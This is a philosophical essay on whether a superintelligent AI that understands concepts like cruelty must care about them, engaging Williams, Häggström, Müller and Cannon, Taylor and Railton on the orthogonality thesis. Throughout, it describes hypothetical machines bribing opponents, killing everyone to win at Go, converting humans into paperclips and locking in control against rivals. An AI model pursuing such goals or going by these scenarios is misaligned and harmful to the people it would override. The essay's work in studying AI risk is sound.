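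None of this would show that the agent shares the evaluation. McDowell wrote that "there need be no difficulty about" an outsider learning to use a community's word without sharing its admiration. He doubted that an outsider could do so without even trying to make sense of that admiration. Williams also allowed that an observer might enter into a community's values only in imagination. Blomberg complains that if grasping an evaluation in imagination is more than knowing a neutral description, neither of them makes clear how it differs from accepting the evaluation. The argument from cruelty to caring works only if there is no such difference, at least for an agent that grasps the evaluation fully.

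## Does understanding cruelty give an agent a motive to avoid it?

Suppose the critic of the orthogonality thesis is right that nobody can apply "cruel" to new cases without grasping its evaluative point. The third step of the argument is that anyone who grasps this point is moved by it. If so, a machine that understood cruelty would want, at least a little, to avoid it. Otherwise, the machine could understand cruelty as well as anyone without being motivated to avoid it.

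### Understanding a concept without living by it

Williams's view does not support the critic here. He wrote of a "sympathetic but nonidentified observer", who, as *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* explains, understands an outlook as an anthropologist or historian does, without sharing it. Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, quotes a later essay in which Williams separates understanding a concept from "possessing it as one's own". Only people who possess a concept as their own are disposed to use it in judgements they identify with.

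The observer can see that the community's judgements are true, and even that they amount to knowledge, without making such judgements himself. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* compares this with judgements about time. People who said before 1969 that no one had walked on the moon knew that this was true. We can explain why they were right, but we can't truly say the same thing now, because we no longer share their position in time. Similarly, the observer doesn't share the community's ethical position. He can talk about the community's concept without using it to judge anything, much as we can talk about a word by putting it in quotation marks.

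Talking about a concept seems to be enough for prediction and planning. Suppose a machine that runs a company is considering dismissing two hundred workers by text message. It needs to predict whether they will find this callous, because if they do, they might go on strike and customers might take their side. Also judging in its own voice that the dismissals were callous would not help it predict the strike.

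Even a defender of inseparability can describe the point of a thick concept in terms an indifferent observer could learn. Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, argues that the facts associated with a thick concept are not logically independent of the reasons it gives people. On this account, groups develop these concepts to regulate how their members treat one another, and properly understanding a concept requires grasping why the group singled out that characteristic. For example, a fishing village whose crews depend on each other in storms has an obvious interest in praising courage, and a stranger who never means to go to sea can understand that interest.

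People can also still understand a concept after they lose the motive that went with it. Williams's example is chastity, which he thought modern societies had given up or drifted away from. A woman who grew up in a strict religious family and has stopped believing may still know at once what her mother will call unchaste, yet feel no inclination to avoid such behavior. Williams would say that the concept is no longer her own, but she can predict her mother's judgments as well as she could when she believed.

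Sometimes people who understand a practice have the opposite motive from those who follow it. Williams imagines visitors from a culture that forbids human sacrifice meeting people who practise it. The visitors may be horrified by the killing of a captive, and he says their horror need not mean they have misunderstood anything. If they learned exactly what made a victim suitable and what the ritual meant to everyone present, they might be even more horrified.

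### The skilled torturer

Someone who wants to hurt people also needs to understand cruelty. A crude interrogator relies on beatings, but a more skilled one notices that a prisoner is proud of his courage and arranges for his friends to hear him beg, or tells him every evening that his daughter may visit tomorrow. To think of these methods, the interrogator has to see what would degrade this particular man, and that hope disappointed every day is worse than no hope. Understanding cruelty better therefore allows him to be crueller. Milder versions are common. *Understanding Sadism*, an essay on people who enjoy hurting others, mentions online gamers who annoy other players for its own sake, and whose enjoyment seems to come partly from knowing how frustrated their targets are.

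A defender of the third step might say that the interrogator feels some revulsion and overcomes it. This may be true of many human torturers, who grew up among people they loved. But an interrogator doesn't seem to need revulsion to do his job, and he would probably do it better without it. The defender may insist that a hidden motive is always present and always outweighed, but such a motive wouldn't protect the prisoner.

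Perhaps a sadist is drawn to cruelty because he sees that it is bad. In that case the evaluative point does motivate him, but it motivates him to be cruel. The critic of the orthogonality thesis needs understanding to motivate an agent to avoid cruelty, so the sadist is a counterexample. A colder interrogator, who wants only a confession and would use kindness if it worked faster, is another.

### Having a reason and being moved by it

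Admirers of thick concepts often say that these concepts provide reasons for action, which can sound like the third step. Davis tries to find a version of this claim that is true. In Davis's sense, a reason is a fact that stands in a certain relation to an agent and an action. For example, the fact that it would be cruel to kick the cat is a reason not to kick it. Philosophers call a reason normative if it favours an action, and motivating if the agent acts on it. An agent can have one kind without the other. A driver heading for a collapsed bridge has a normative reason to stop, even if she doesn't know it has collapsed.

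One version of the claim is that only thick concepts provide reasons. Davis quickly gives this up, because the fact that a coat is waterproof is a reason to buy it, and "waterproof" is not an evaluative word. The more promising version is that whenever a thick concept applies to an action an agent is considering, that is a reason for or against the action, though other reasons may outweigh it.

The main objection is that the thick concept may add nothing to the reasons for acting. Suppose it would be generous to compliment Thomas because he has had an upset or lacks confidence. These facts seem to be the real reasons for the compliment. Davis answers with aesthetic examples. Two colours on a wall may be garish together, and there may be nothing more to say about what is wrong with them.

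But Davis concedes that the objection seems to succeed for virtue and vice words, including "cruel". Davis makes this concession after considering the philosopher Roger Crisp's view that people apply such words correctly only after taking everything relevant into account. For example, kicking the cat isn't cruel if that is the only way to make it let go of a baby rabbit and the kick will hurt the cat less than the rabbit would otherwise suffer. If Crisp is right, calling an act "cruel" sums up the reasons against it without adding another.

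Even if thick concepts always provided normative reasons, the third step would not follow. Davis defends the claim using an account of reasons on which a fact can be a reason for an agent who doesn't know it or doesn't care about it. A paperclip maximiser would then have a strong reason to avoid cruelty but would ignore it.

On Williams's rival account, an agent has a reason to do something only if it would serve some motivation the agent already has, after correcting for ignorance and error. In an example of his that Davis discusses, a man abuses his wife, and treating her better would serve nothing he cares about. Williams accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that the man has no reason to be nicer to her. A paperclip maximiser would likewise have no reason to avoid cruelty, unless cruelty reduced the number of paperclips it could make.

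Davis also describes an argument by the philosopher Ulrike Heuer that bears directly on the third step. Suppose that believing an act is cruel is enough by itself to motivate someone. Then an outsider who has learned the concept should be moved as much as an insider, since he can hold the same belief. But Williams says he isn't. The insider must therefore have something the outsider lacks, which seems to be a separate disposition to act on the belief. Heuer uses this to argue that Williams's views about thick concepts and about reasons don't fit together. Even so, anyone who accepts that such outsiders exist has to give up the third step.

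One could reply that the outsider doesn't really have the concept. Davis considers this reply but thinks it is probably inconsistent with Williams's picture. Davis prefers to say that "cruel" is part of someone's motivation if she is disposed to find cruelty relevant when she decides what to do. This disposition is not the same as a desire to avoid cruelty, and a machine could have something close to it without being kind. For example, if cruel treatment tended to provoke lawsuits, checking each of its plans for cruelty would help the machine avoid them.

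### Judgement internalism and the amoralist

The critic needs a theory on which evaluating something and being moved by it go together. The best-known candidate is judgement internalism, and Dung distinguishes two forms of it:

- Strong internalism: necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
- Conditional internalism: necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges this is motivated to do it if she meets a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

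A woman with severe depression might judge that she ought to visit her sick brother but feel no motivation to go. Her case would refute strong internalism, but a conditional internalist can say that she is not in a normal state of mind.

Conditional internalism gives the critic little help, because a machine may not meet the condition. If the condition is being psychologically normal by human standards, a machine does not meet it. The condition might instead be practical rationality. If that includes responding properly to moral reasons, a machine could be extremely clever without being practically rational. If it includes only good planning, the theory implies that every good planner is motivated by the moral judgements it makes, and few people who doubt strong internalism would accept that.

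Internalism is also a theory about what people judge they ought to do, and someone may call a punishment cruel while thinking that justice requires it. To support the third step, internalists would have to add that anyone who judges an act cruel has some motivation against it. This claim would be easier to defend if "cruel" partly means "bad", as Elstein and Hurka think, because internalists might also hold that anyone who judges an act bad has some motivation against it.

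The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist, who understands morality well and is not moved by it. Dung mentions professors of moral philosophy, and we can imagine one who writes excellent papers on honesty and gives her students sound advice but feels no inclination to be honest herself. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists, who reject internalism, can accept that the professor sincerely judges that lying is wrong and doesn't care. Strong internalists have to deny that her judgment is sincere.

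Philosophers are divided on this. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgement, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 16.74 per cent gave some other answer. The total exceeds 100 per cent, presumably because people could give more than one answer. Dung adds that many researchers accept only a weaker form of internalism, so support for the strong form must be below 41.18 per cent.

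### Häggström's argument from moral realism

Olle Häggström makes the most direct attempt to get from internalism to a machine that acts morally. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he calls the argument's premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order": there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. If all three are true, a superintelligence would act morally. One that had been making paperclips would stop, unless morality required making them.

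Häggström is sceptical of the package and presents it as a way his own defence of the orthogonality thesis might fail. He shows that the first two premises are not enough. Suppose a machine that wants only to win at Go plans to kill everyone to improve its chances. Someone tells it that this would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave the world with less pleasure. The machine can agree and still carry out its plan, because it cares about neither. Even if one of these standards were objectively correct and the machine learned this, it would not follow without the third premise that the machine would change its plan. The third premise is also stronger than strong internalism. An internalist can allow that a moral motive is weak and loses to a stronger one, but under Häggström's premise the machine must act on what it knows.

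Moral realism, the first premise, is popular among metaethicists. In the survey Dung cites, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards it, and 25.88 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. But the argument works only for people who accept both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower.

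*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an essay on an internet forum, gives a more cautious version of the argument. It claims that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The essay grants that strong externalists can reject the step from belief to motive, and that a paperclip maximiser may exist somewhere among all possible designs. Because of this second concession, it doesn't dispute the version of the thesis that is only about which agents are possible.

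Two comments below the essay raise serious objections. One is that each premise describes only a tendency, perhaps a weak one, and a chain of weak tendencies doesn't make the conclusion likely. The other is that believing "there is an objectively privileged system that forbids this" is different from believing "this is wrong". A machine might discover such a system as physicists discover a particle, without gaining any motive to follow it.

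People might not welcome even an agent that acted on the moral truth. Häggström considers the possibility that this truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would kill us all, because human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement of matter for that purpose.

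### A machine that fails to make moral judgements

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to a moral machine. He argues that internalism is a claim about what must be true for someone to count as having made a moral judgement, not about what such judgements will cause. Similarly, volunteers are unpaid by definition, but an employer can still pay workers he calls volunteers, in which case they are not volunteers.

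Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism allows for this, but implies that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

Internalists don't attribute the amoralist's failure to make real moral judgements to a lack of intelligence. Some say, following Hare, that she uses "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call obligatory. Others say that she lacks real competence with moral words. Dung points out that in both cases the reason is that her judgements don't play the right role in motivating her. A machine with the same defect could still write the best ethics papers in the world. We could refuse to call it superintelligent because it doesn't know that killing is wrong, but that would be a choice about how to use the word.

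The third step of the argument from cruelty has the same problem. A critic can insist that nobody fully understands "cruel" without being moved by it. Then the interrogator does not fully understand cruelty, and the woman who left her religion no longer fully understands chastity. But both can predict and plan with great skill. If they can do this without full understanding, the critic can no longer rely on the first step, which says that a very intelligent agent must command human concepts. If the interrogator's grasp of cruelty does count as command of the concept, the first step is plausible again, but he is a counterexample to the third. The argument looks sound only if "understand" means one thing in the first step and another in the third.

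To repair the argument, the critic would have to show that caring about cruelty improves some ability that a superintelligence needs. Railton's suggestion about moral learning, if true, would provide such a link. But the meaning of "cruel" alone could not establish this claim about how minds learn.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Other critics think the defenders of the thesis are the ones who change the meaning of a word. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis.

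Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal an agent happens to have. So the argument is invalid. Using general intelligence in both premises would make it valid, but they think the orthogonality thesis would then be false, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A child raised to care only about counting grains of sand could grow up, wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop.

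Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary improvement on AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They do not expect it to think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. Since "honourable" is a thick concept, they are in effect asking how a machine could understand bribery without understanding that it is dishonourable.

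Häggström replies that a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in two senses. The agent may be able to consider it, or may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that people can, including thoughts about promises and killing, but it won't accept them all. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it will reject the claim that keeping a promise is, other things being equal, better than breaking it.

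His reply assumes that "better" has no objective meaning that the machine would be bound to discover and act on, which is why he goes on to discuss moral realism. But the machine could understand dishonour as Williams's observer does, and put that understanding to bad use. It could know that its opponent would be ashamed to take a bribe, and so offer the money as a donation to her daughter's school.

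Häggström also thinks that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal and would sometimes do so, though nobody knows how often. He expects it to change the goal only rarely. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips would result. Switching would normally mean fewer, so it doesn't switch. Dung makes a similar point against Müller and Cannon, who show that a superintelligence would be able to reconsider its goals. Dung argues that it might still have no motive to change them.

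Yet people do seem to change their final goals on reflection. Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might differ. The first is that people's final goals may really be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe, since hunger strikers act against the drive for food, sometimes until they die. The second is that a process separate from a machine's reasoning may fix its goals, even if this isn't true of people. This is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on any theory of human motivation. Häggström suggests that people may change their goals because they don't know clearly what they want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them.

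Müller and Cannon's examples of reflection don't show that reasoning alone can produce a new final goal. They describe a general who gives up a battle to win the war, and an adult who lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. But the general already wanted to win the war, and the adult already cared about the child. A paperclip maximiser would also give up one factory to save ten, without changing its final goal.

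They consider repairing the argument for AI risk by supposing that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply by asking whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. They add that the repaired argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. But a machine without moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to do something else, such as make paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis is the claim that such a machine is possible.

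The disagreement about risk is then smaller than it looks. Häggström argues that either premise requires only instrumental intelligence, because a machine skilled enough at making paperclips could turn the world into them. Müller and Cannon agree that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They doubt that a Go-playing AI could look beyond the board to banks and power supplies without also being able to look beyond its goal. They may be right, but a machine looking for more ways to win would not need to consider whether winning matters.

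### Is the thesis true by definition?

Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if there are moral facts, any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and nobody can fully comprehend them without being moved to act on them. The thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, and an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other part of full rationality, or some faculty needed to fully comprehend moral facts.

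This works only if a machine can predict and plan without the missing faculty. A critic may doubt that it can when people are involved, because if moral facts influence how people behave, a machine that could not comprehend those facts would predict people badly. On this argument, a machine would have to learn moral facts to outwit us, and learning them would make it moral.

But people act on their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. To predict whom an inquisitor will burn, we need to know what he thinks God wants, not whether he is right. The moral facts themselves would help with prediction only if people tended to discover them over time, because we could then use the facts to predict where opinion was heading. In that case, a machine that could not comprehend them might be slightly worse at long-range forecasts, which would count against the strong version of the thesis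 but not the possibility version.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at getting whatever one wants, but this doesn't make it trivially true that intelligence can go with any goal. Suppose we define a good cook as someone who can make any dish well. The definition doesn't mention enjoying food, but it might still be impossible to become a good cook without enjoying it, because nobody else would taste the sauce often enough. Similarly, Bostrom's definition doesn't mention kindness, but it could turn out that no agent can learn to predict people without coming to care about them. His definition rules out some objections, such as the complaint that making paperclips is unwise, but not this one.

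Defenders sometimes come close to making the thesis true by definition through their use of the term "final goal". The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not take a broader view, see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. A defender could explain away any machine's change of heart this way. Häggström later admitted that there was "a bit of circularity" in his answer, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the critic denies. It would be fairer to ask whether a machine that had learned everything people know about cruelty could go on making paperclips as before, whatever we call its goal.

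## Would learning more change an agent's goals?

A paperclip maximiser may be able to understand cruelty without giving up its goal. But a superintelligence would also learn physics, economics, psychology and a great deal that no human knows, and learning that much might change what it wants.

An agent has to describe what it wants in terms of what it thinks exists, so learning that it was wrong about what exists might give it new goals. Knowledge might also settle moral disputes, in which case agents that knew enough would tend to agree about what is worth doing.

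### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that becoming more intelligent shifts an agent's goals without determining where they end up. She thinks agents do not divide neatly into beliefs, which change as they learn, and values, which stay the same. This view is called the obliqueness thesis because it places intelligence and goals at a slant to each other. It falls between the view that they are at right angles, so that either can change without the other, and the view that they lie on a single line, so that greater intelligence brings every agent closer to the same goals.

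Suppose a hundred agents start with a hundred different goals and spend a thousand years learning. According to the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, each could keep its original goal without becoming less intelligent. If goals converge to a point, all hundred agents will end up wanting the same thing. Taylor would expect many of the goals to change, but would still expect the agents to want different things.

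Taylor rejects convergence because the standard theories of ideal rationality constrain an agent's preferences too little. They require the preferences to be consistent, so that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. But they don't specify what an agent should prefer, so two perfectly consistent agents could want opposite things.

Taylor also has an argument from consistency against the strong version. Suppose a simple agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one it prefers. A trader can keep offering it the drink it prefers to its current one until it runs out of pennies. A more intelligent agent would probably notice this and revise its preferences, so high intelligence is harder to combine with inconsistent preferences than with consistent ones. This is an exception to the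 strong version, but it does not affect the usual example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, because that goal is consistent.

Taylor's next argument is that an agent's behaviour does not show where its beliefs stop and its values begin. In decision theory, an agent works out what an action is worth by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose Nora thinks the chance of rain is one in three. She gives having an umbrella in the rain a value of 6, having none in the rain 0, carrying one on a dry day 2, and going without on a dry day 4. For her:

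- taking the umbrella is worth 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2 = 3.33;
- leaving it at home is worth 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 2.67.

So she takes it. Her brother Leo thinks the chance of rain is one in two, but he cares half as much as she does about what happens on a rainy day. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 2 = 2.5, and leaving it is worth 2, so he takes it too. His totals are always three-quarters of hers, so they will make the same choice every time. They will still agree after hearing a weather forecast, because it will change their odds by the same factor.

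Nobody could tell from their choices whether Leo expects more rain than Nora does or dislikes it more. Taylor concludes that values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence if we can redescribe them as beliefs in this way, since beliefs clearly depend on intelligence. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. It also offers little reassurance about a paperclip maximiser, because the machine would build the same factories under every redescription.

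Logical induction, a mathematical procedure for assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, shows how something could keep changing without converging on one answer. A growing number of programs bet on the statements in a market, which pays out when a theorem prover settles one. Some statements will never be settled, and the procedure could end up giving them very different probabilities depending on how it was set up. Their probabilities still change as the programs discover how these statements are related to others. Taylor suspects that values are similar. The model shows that an agent could hold its goals in the same form as its guesses about mathematics, but a designer might be able to store a goal separately, where changes to those guesses would not affect it.

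### A machine that promotes courage

Taylor's argument from changes in ontology bears most directly on thick concepts. An ontology is a theory of what exists. When an agent discovers that its ontology was wrong, it has to decide what its old goal means in the new one. People have had this problem with death. Doctors used to treat death as a single event. Then ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and anyone whose goal was never to treat a living person as dead had to decide which of these patients were alive.

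Suppose that engineers build a machine whose final goal is to promote courage among firefighters. It starts with a crude theory of the mind, in which everybody has a certain quantity of fear that rises with danger. It counts people as courageous if they go into danger for a good purpose in spite of their fear. Sixty out of a hundred firefighters are willing to enter the worst fires. The machine gives all hundred a drug that reduces fear, and the number rises to ninety. They all still say that the fire could kill them, so the machine concludes that they are still somewhat afraid and that it has made thirty more people courageous.

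Then it learns more psychology and discovers that what it called "fear" was two things, a feeling of dread and a judgement that something is dangerous. The drug eliminates the dread but leaves the judgement. If courage means going into a danger that you recognise, ninety firefighters are courageous and the drug worked. But if it means going in despite dread, none are, and the machine has destroyed the courage of the sixty who had it.

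Everything the machine now knows about brains is compatible with both answers. It could ask the firefighters what they mean by "courage", but they may disagree, and its goal was never to satisfy a majority of them. It could also ask what was good about courage. If the point was to rescue people, it should hand out more of the drug, but if the point was self-mastery, it should ban it. A machine that has only counted people going into fires may have no view about which it was. Two copies of it could decide differently, with one handing out the drug and the other confiscating it. Learning would then have changed what they pursue without making them pursue the same thing.

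A defender of the strong version can reply that the goal is hard to achieve, not hard to have. If it is hard to say what courage is, anyone would find it hard to promote, including a contractor whom aliens paid a million dollars for each courageous firefighter. This reply is mostly right, but the contractor could try to find out what the aliens would pay for, while a machine that wants courage for its own sake has no client to ask. That may make the goal slightly harder to have, which would count slightly against the strong version.

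Paperclips are a better goal in this respect. Taylor thinks they too would seem less and less natural to a mind as its physics advanced, and the machine might have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts. But its answer would not matter much to us, since it would use us as raw material either way.

Learning more would eliminate a few goals. A machine that wanted only to please Zeus would have nothing to pursue once it discovered that Zeus does not exist. The possibility version therefore needs an exception for goals that rest on a false belief, alongside Armstrong's exceptions, but this does not rule out a paperclip maximiser. Obliqueness threatens mainly the strong version. It may even support the likelihood version, because learning might cause a machine to lose the decent goals its engineers gave it.

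### Values that say what to ignore

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces values and knowledge to a common origin in living things. Heylighen has a further reason for thinking they cannot be separated, which is that an agent needs a way to ignore almost everything. If a chess player has about thirty possible moves at each turn and a game lasts sixty turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess is far more complicated, so a machine that tried to calculate how every possible action would affect its supply of paperclips would never get as far as acting.

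This is known as the frame problem. A machine that cared about a single goal and ignored everything else would be paralysed. Animals avoid the problem because they have many separate values that direct their attention. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without having to calculate the risk of poison. Heylighen thinks that language models avoid it by learning what is relevant and what is acceptable at the same time, from human writing. If someone asked a model to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, it would not suggest using human bodies, because almost nothing that people write would lead it to that idea.

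Chess programs, however, beat the best human players without examining all those sequences. They use quick estimates of which positions look promising, and all the estimates serve the one goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to attend to the price of steel and ignore birdsong. Because of the frame problem, it would need rules of thumb, but it could follow them without wanting anything except paperclips for its own sake, and none of those rules would have to involve kindness. Heylighen may be right about how today's language models behave by default, but how firmly they hold the values they absorb has to be tested by experiment. In experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

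### Selection pressure

Taylor's thesis does not specify which way goals will drift. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that draws on Taylor and the philosopher Nick Land, argues that competition will push goals towards intelligence itself. It concedes that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. But it disputes the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself would remain bound to some simple goal it happened to acquire in training.

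Suppose two machines compete for the same metals and energy. The first machine's goal is to make paperclips, and the second's is to become more capable. The first has to keep a stable idea of a paperclip even when its theories of physics change radically, and it has to reject any change to its motives that would make it a better competitor but a worse maker of paperclips. It also has to make some paperclips eventually. If both machines double in size every year, but the first turns one per cent of itself into paperclips each time, the second will be about 2.7 times as large as the first after a century and about 150 times as large after five centuries.

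A patient paperclip maximiser would avoid most of this disadvantage by making no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. Until then it would do science and gather resources just as the other machine did, because these are useful for almost any goal. The essay accepts that this is possible, but doubts that such a goal would survive long periods of self-revision and surprise. Although that doubt is reasonable, the disadvantage is now only the resources the maximiser needs to remember its goal, rather than a share of everything it owns.

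The author also argues from human history that evolved drives broaden as knowledge grows. An urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the early universe, and a desire for status has helped produce rockets and abstract mathematics. On this view, it would be odd if a far greater intelligence kept its first goal as rigidly as a bacterium seeks sugar. But not all human drives have broadened this way. An astronomer may love her children, and learning more physics does not turn that love into a general enthusiasm for intelligence.

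One reader objected in the comments below the essay that even the strong version of the orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, if necessary in a universe without competitors. It does not imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from a struggle for resources. This seems correct, so the argument counts more against the likelihood version than against the strong version named in the essay's title.

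The author also objects that the usual story contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely notice that its goal was an accident of training. A reader replied that the machine would notice but not care. People know that natural selection explains why they love their children, and they still love them.

It is also unclear whether competition favours intelligence. Ants are very successful without much of it, and simple machines that replicated using few resources and adopted one another's best methods might outcompete cleverer ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people to control the world, and that people could change ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. But even if competition did favour intelligence, "more intelligence" may not be a single goal. A mind could develop in endless directions, even within mathematics alone,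 and agents that all valued intelligence could still fight over which to take.

The author considers lock-in the hardest case. A machine with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might gain a decisive advantage once and then prevent any rival from arising, which would end selection. The author replies that ruling everything would be very demanding, because the ruler would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully foresee. Rome and the British Empire each dominated much of the world they knew, and neither could stop adapting without declining. This shows that the ruler would need to stay intelligent, but it could do so in order to protect its paperclips.

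Some of this can be tested. The author would become less confident if increasingly capable models kept exactly the goals they were trained on even as their understanding of the world changed greatly, or if agents that aimed at intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow goals. If the argument succeeds, we should expect fewer paperclip maximisers but should not expect to be any safer. The author thinks the winning agent might not care whether people survive.

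### Railton's hypothesis

The case for expecting kinder machines is stronger if ethics is part of how an intelligent agent learns. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to ethically relevant features of a situation have a common origin. If so, engineers could not add ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, and removing it later would damage the rest of that intelligence.

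Railton's model is the human infant. A baby depends on other people, so she has to predict what they will do, and to do that well she has to represent what they want and believe. At first she may use her own mind as a guide, but other people differ from her, and she predicts them better once she represents their minds in their own right. Railton compares her to a foraging animal, which finds food more efficiently with a map that is not centred on itself. Ethical judgement needs a similar map, one that shows how an action affects each person and not only me.

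Babies also need to trust before they have proof. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until she had checked that they were reliable would never learn anything, since she would need her eyes to check. She also has to trust the people around her in this way, though to a lesser degree. Railton adds that toddlers will help a stranger finish a task without any reward, and that children of three or four will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, often without having been taught to.

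If the two abilities have a common basis, people who lack one should tend to have trouble with the other. Railton finds some evidence of this in psychopathy. The psychopaths in the research he cites have serious problems with attention and impulse control, unlike the cold geniuses often seen in films. They are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves, and so have difficulty sticking to long-term plans.

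This evidence is only suggestive, as Railton says. A single disturbance in the human brain might damage both concern for others and self-control even if neither depends on the other, so a machine with no concern for anyone might still have excellent self-control. Railton also admits that people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who exploit others, can be quite intelligent and successful over the long term. He answers that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. Self-driving cars that shared their data, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data for strategic advantage.

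The example of the cars shows why learners might need to cooperate, but they could do so without caring about anyone else. A paperclip maximiser could run a million copies of itself, which would share data honestly because they all wanted paperclips, and they would make an excellent community of inquirers. It could also read what human scientists had already published.

Dung objects that the hypothesis connects intelligence with moral ability, while the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence only from final goals. A superintelligence could answer moral questions better than anyone and still be an amoralist.

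This is a little too quick, because by sensitivity to ethical concerns Railton means both detecting ethically relevant features and responding to them appropriately. Railton describes machines that would give other people's goals some weight of their own when choosing what to do. Such a machine would care about people in the sense that matters here. But most of the evidence concerns detection. A child has to know what her mother wants in order to predict what she will do. Children often want to help too, but the evidence from infancy does not show that a learner without this wish would learn less about the world.

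If the hypothesis is true, the possibility version could still be true, but the likelihood version would be in doubt. So would the strong version, because a machine without ethics would be less intelligent as a result.

### Would the facts bring agreement?

Many philosophers have hoped that knowledge would bring moral agreement. Moral realists have a particular reason to hope so, because endless disagreement can look like evidence that there is no moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Realists try to show that few actual disagreements are radical.

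Richard Boyd points out that people who disagree about morality often disagree about nonmoral facts first. Michael Smith argues that many moral disagreements have causes like those that produce disagreement in science, such as poor evidence or faulty reasoning. David Brink thinks an important cause is that people rarely reflect systematically on their moral views. A man might think it is wrong to let a child drown to save his shoes, and also that he has no duty to help distant children, without ever asking whether the two views are consistent. Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, even among philosophers, because people have reasoned about morality free from religious constraints for a relatively short time.

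Self-interest explains some of the remaining disagreements. A slave owner stands to lose a fortune if he admits that slavery is wrong. Other disagreements may be only apparent. Two societies that disagree about polygamy may share basic principles but live in conditions where those principles support different kinds of marriage.

It is hard to say how much moral disagreement these explanations account for, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. If anger distorts moral judgement, a dispute between two angry people may not be radical. But anger sometimes helps people notice an injustice that calmer people miss. A realist could also count any failure to see the moral truth as a shortcoming, but that would rule out radical disagreement by definition, and we would learn nothing about people from the claim that there is none. The extent of radical disagreement is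 largely an empirical question, and anthropologists, historians and survey researchers have gathered evidence on it.

### Two people and a machine on the death penalty

People with the same values can disagree about the death penalty because they hold different factual beliefs. Suppose that Anna and Ben judge it only by how many lives it saves or takes, and that they count every life equally, including the murderer's. Both then value an execution that prevents *d* murders at *d* − 1. Anna believes that each execution prevents two murders, so she values it at 2 − 1 = 1 and supports the death penalty. Ben believes that executions prevent no murders, so he values each one at 0 − 1 = −1 and opposes it.

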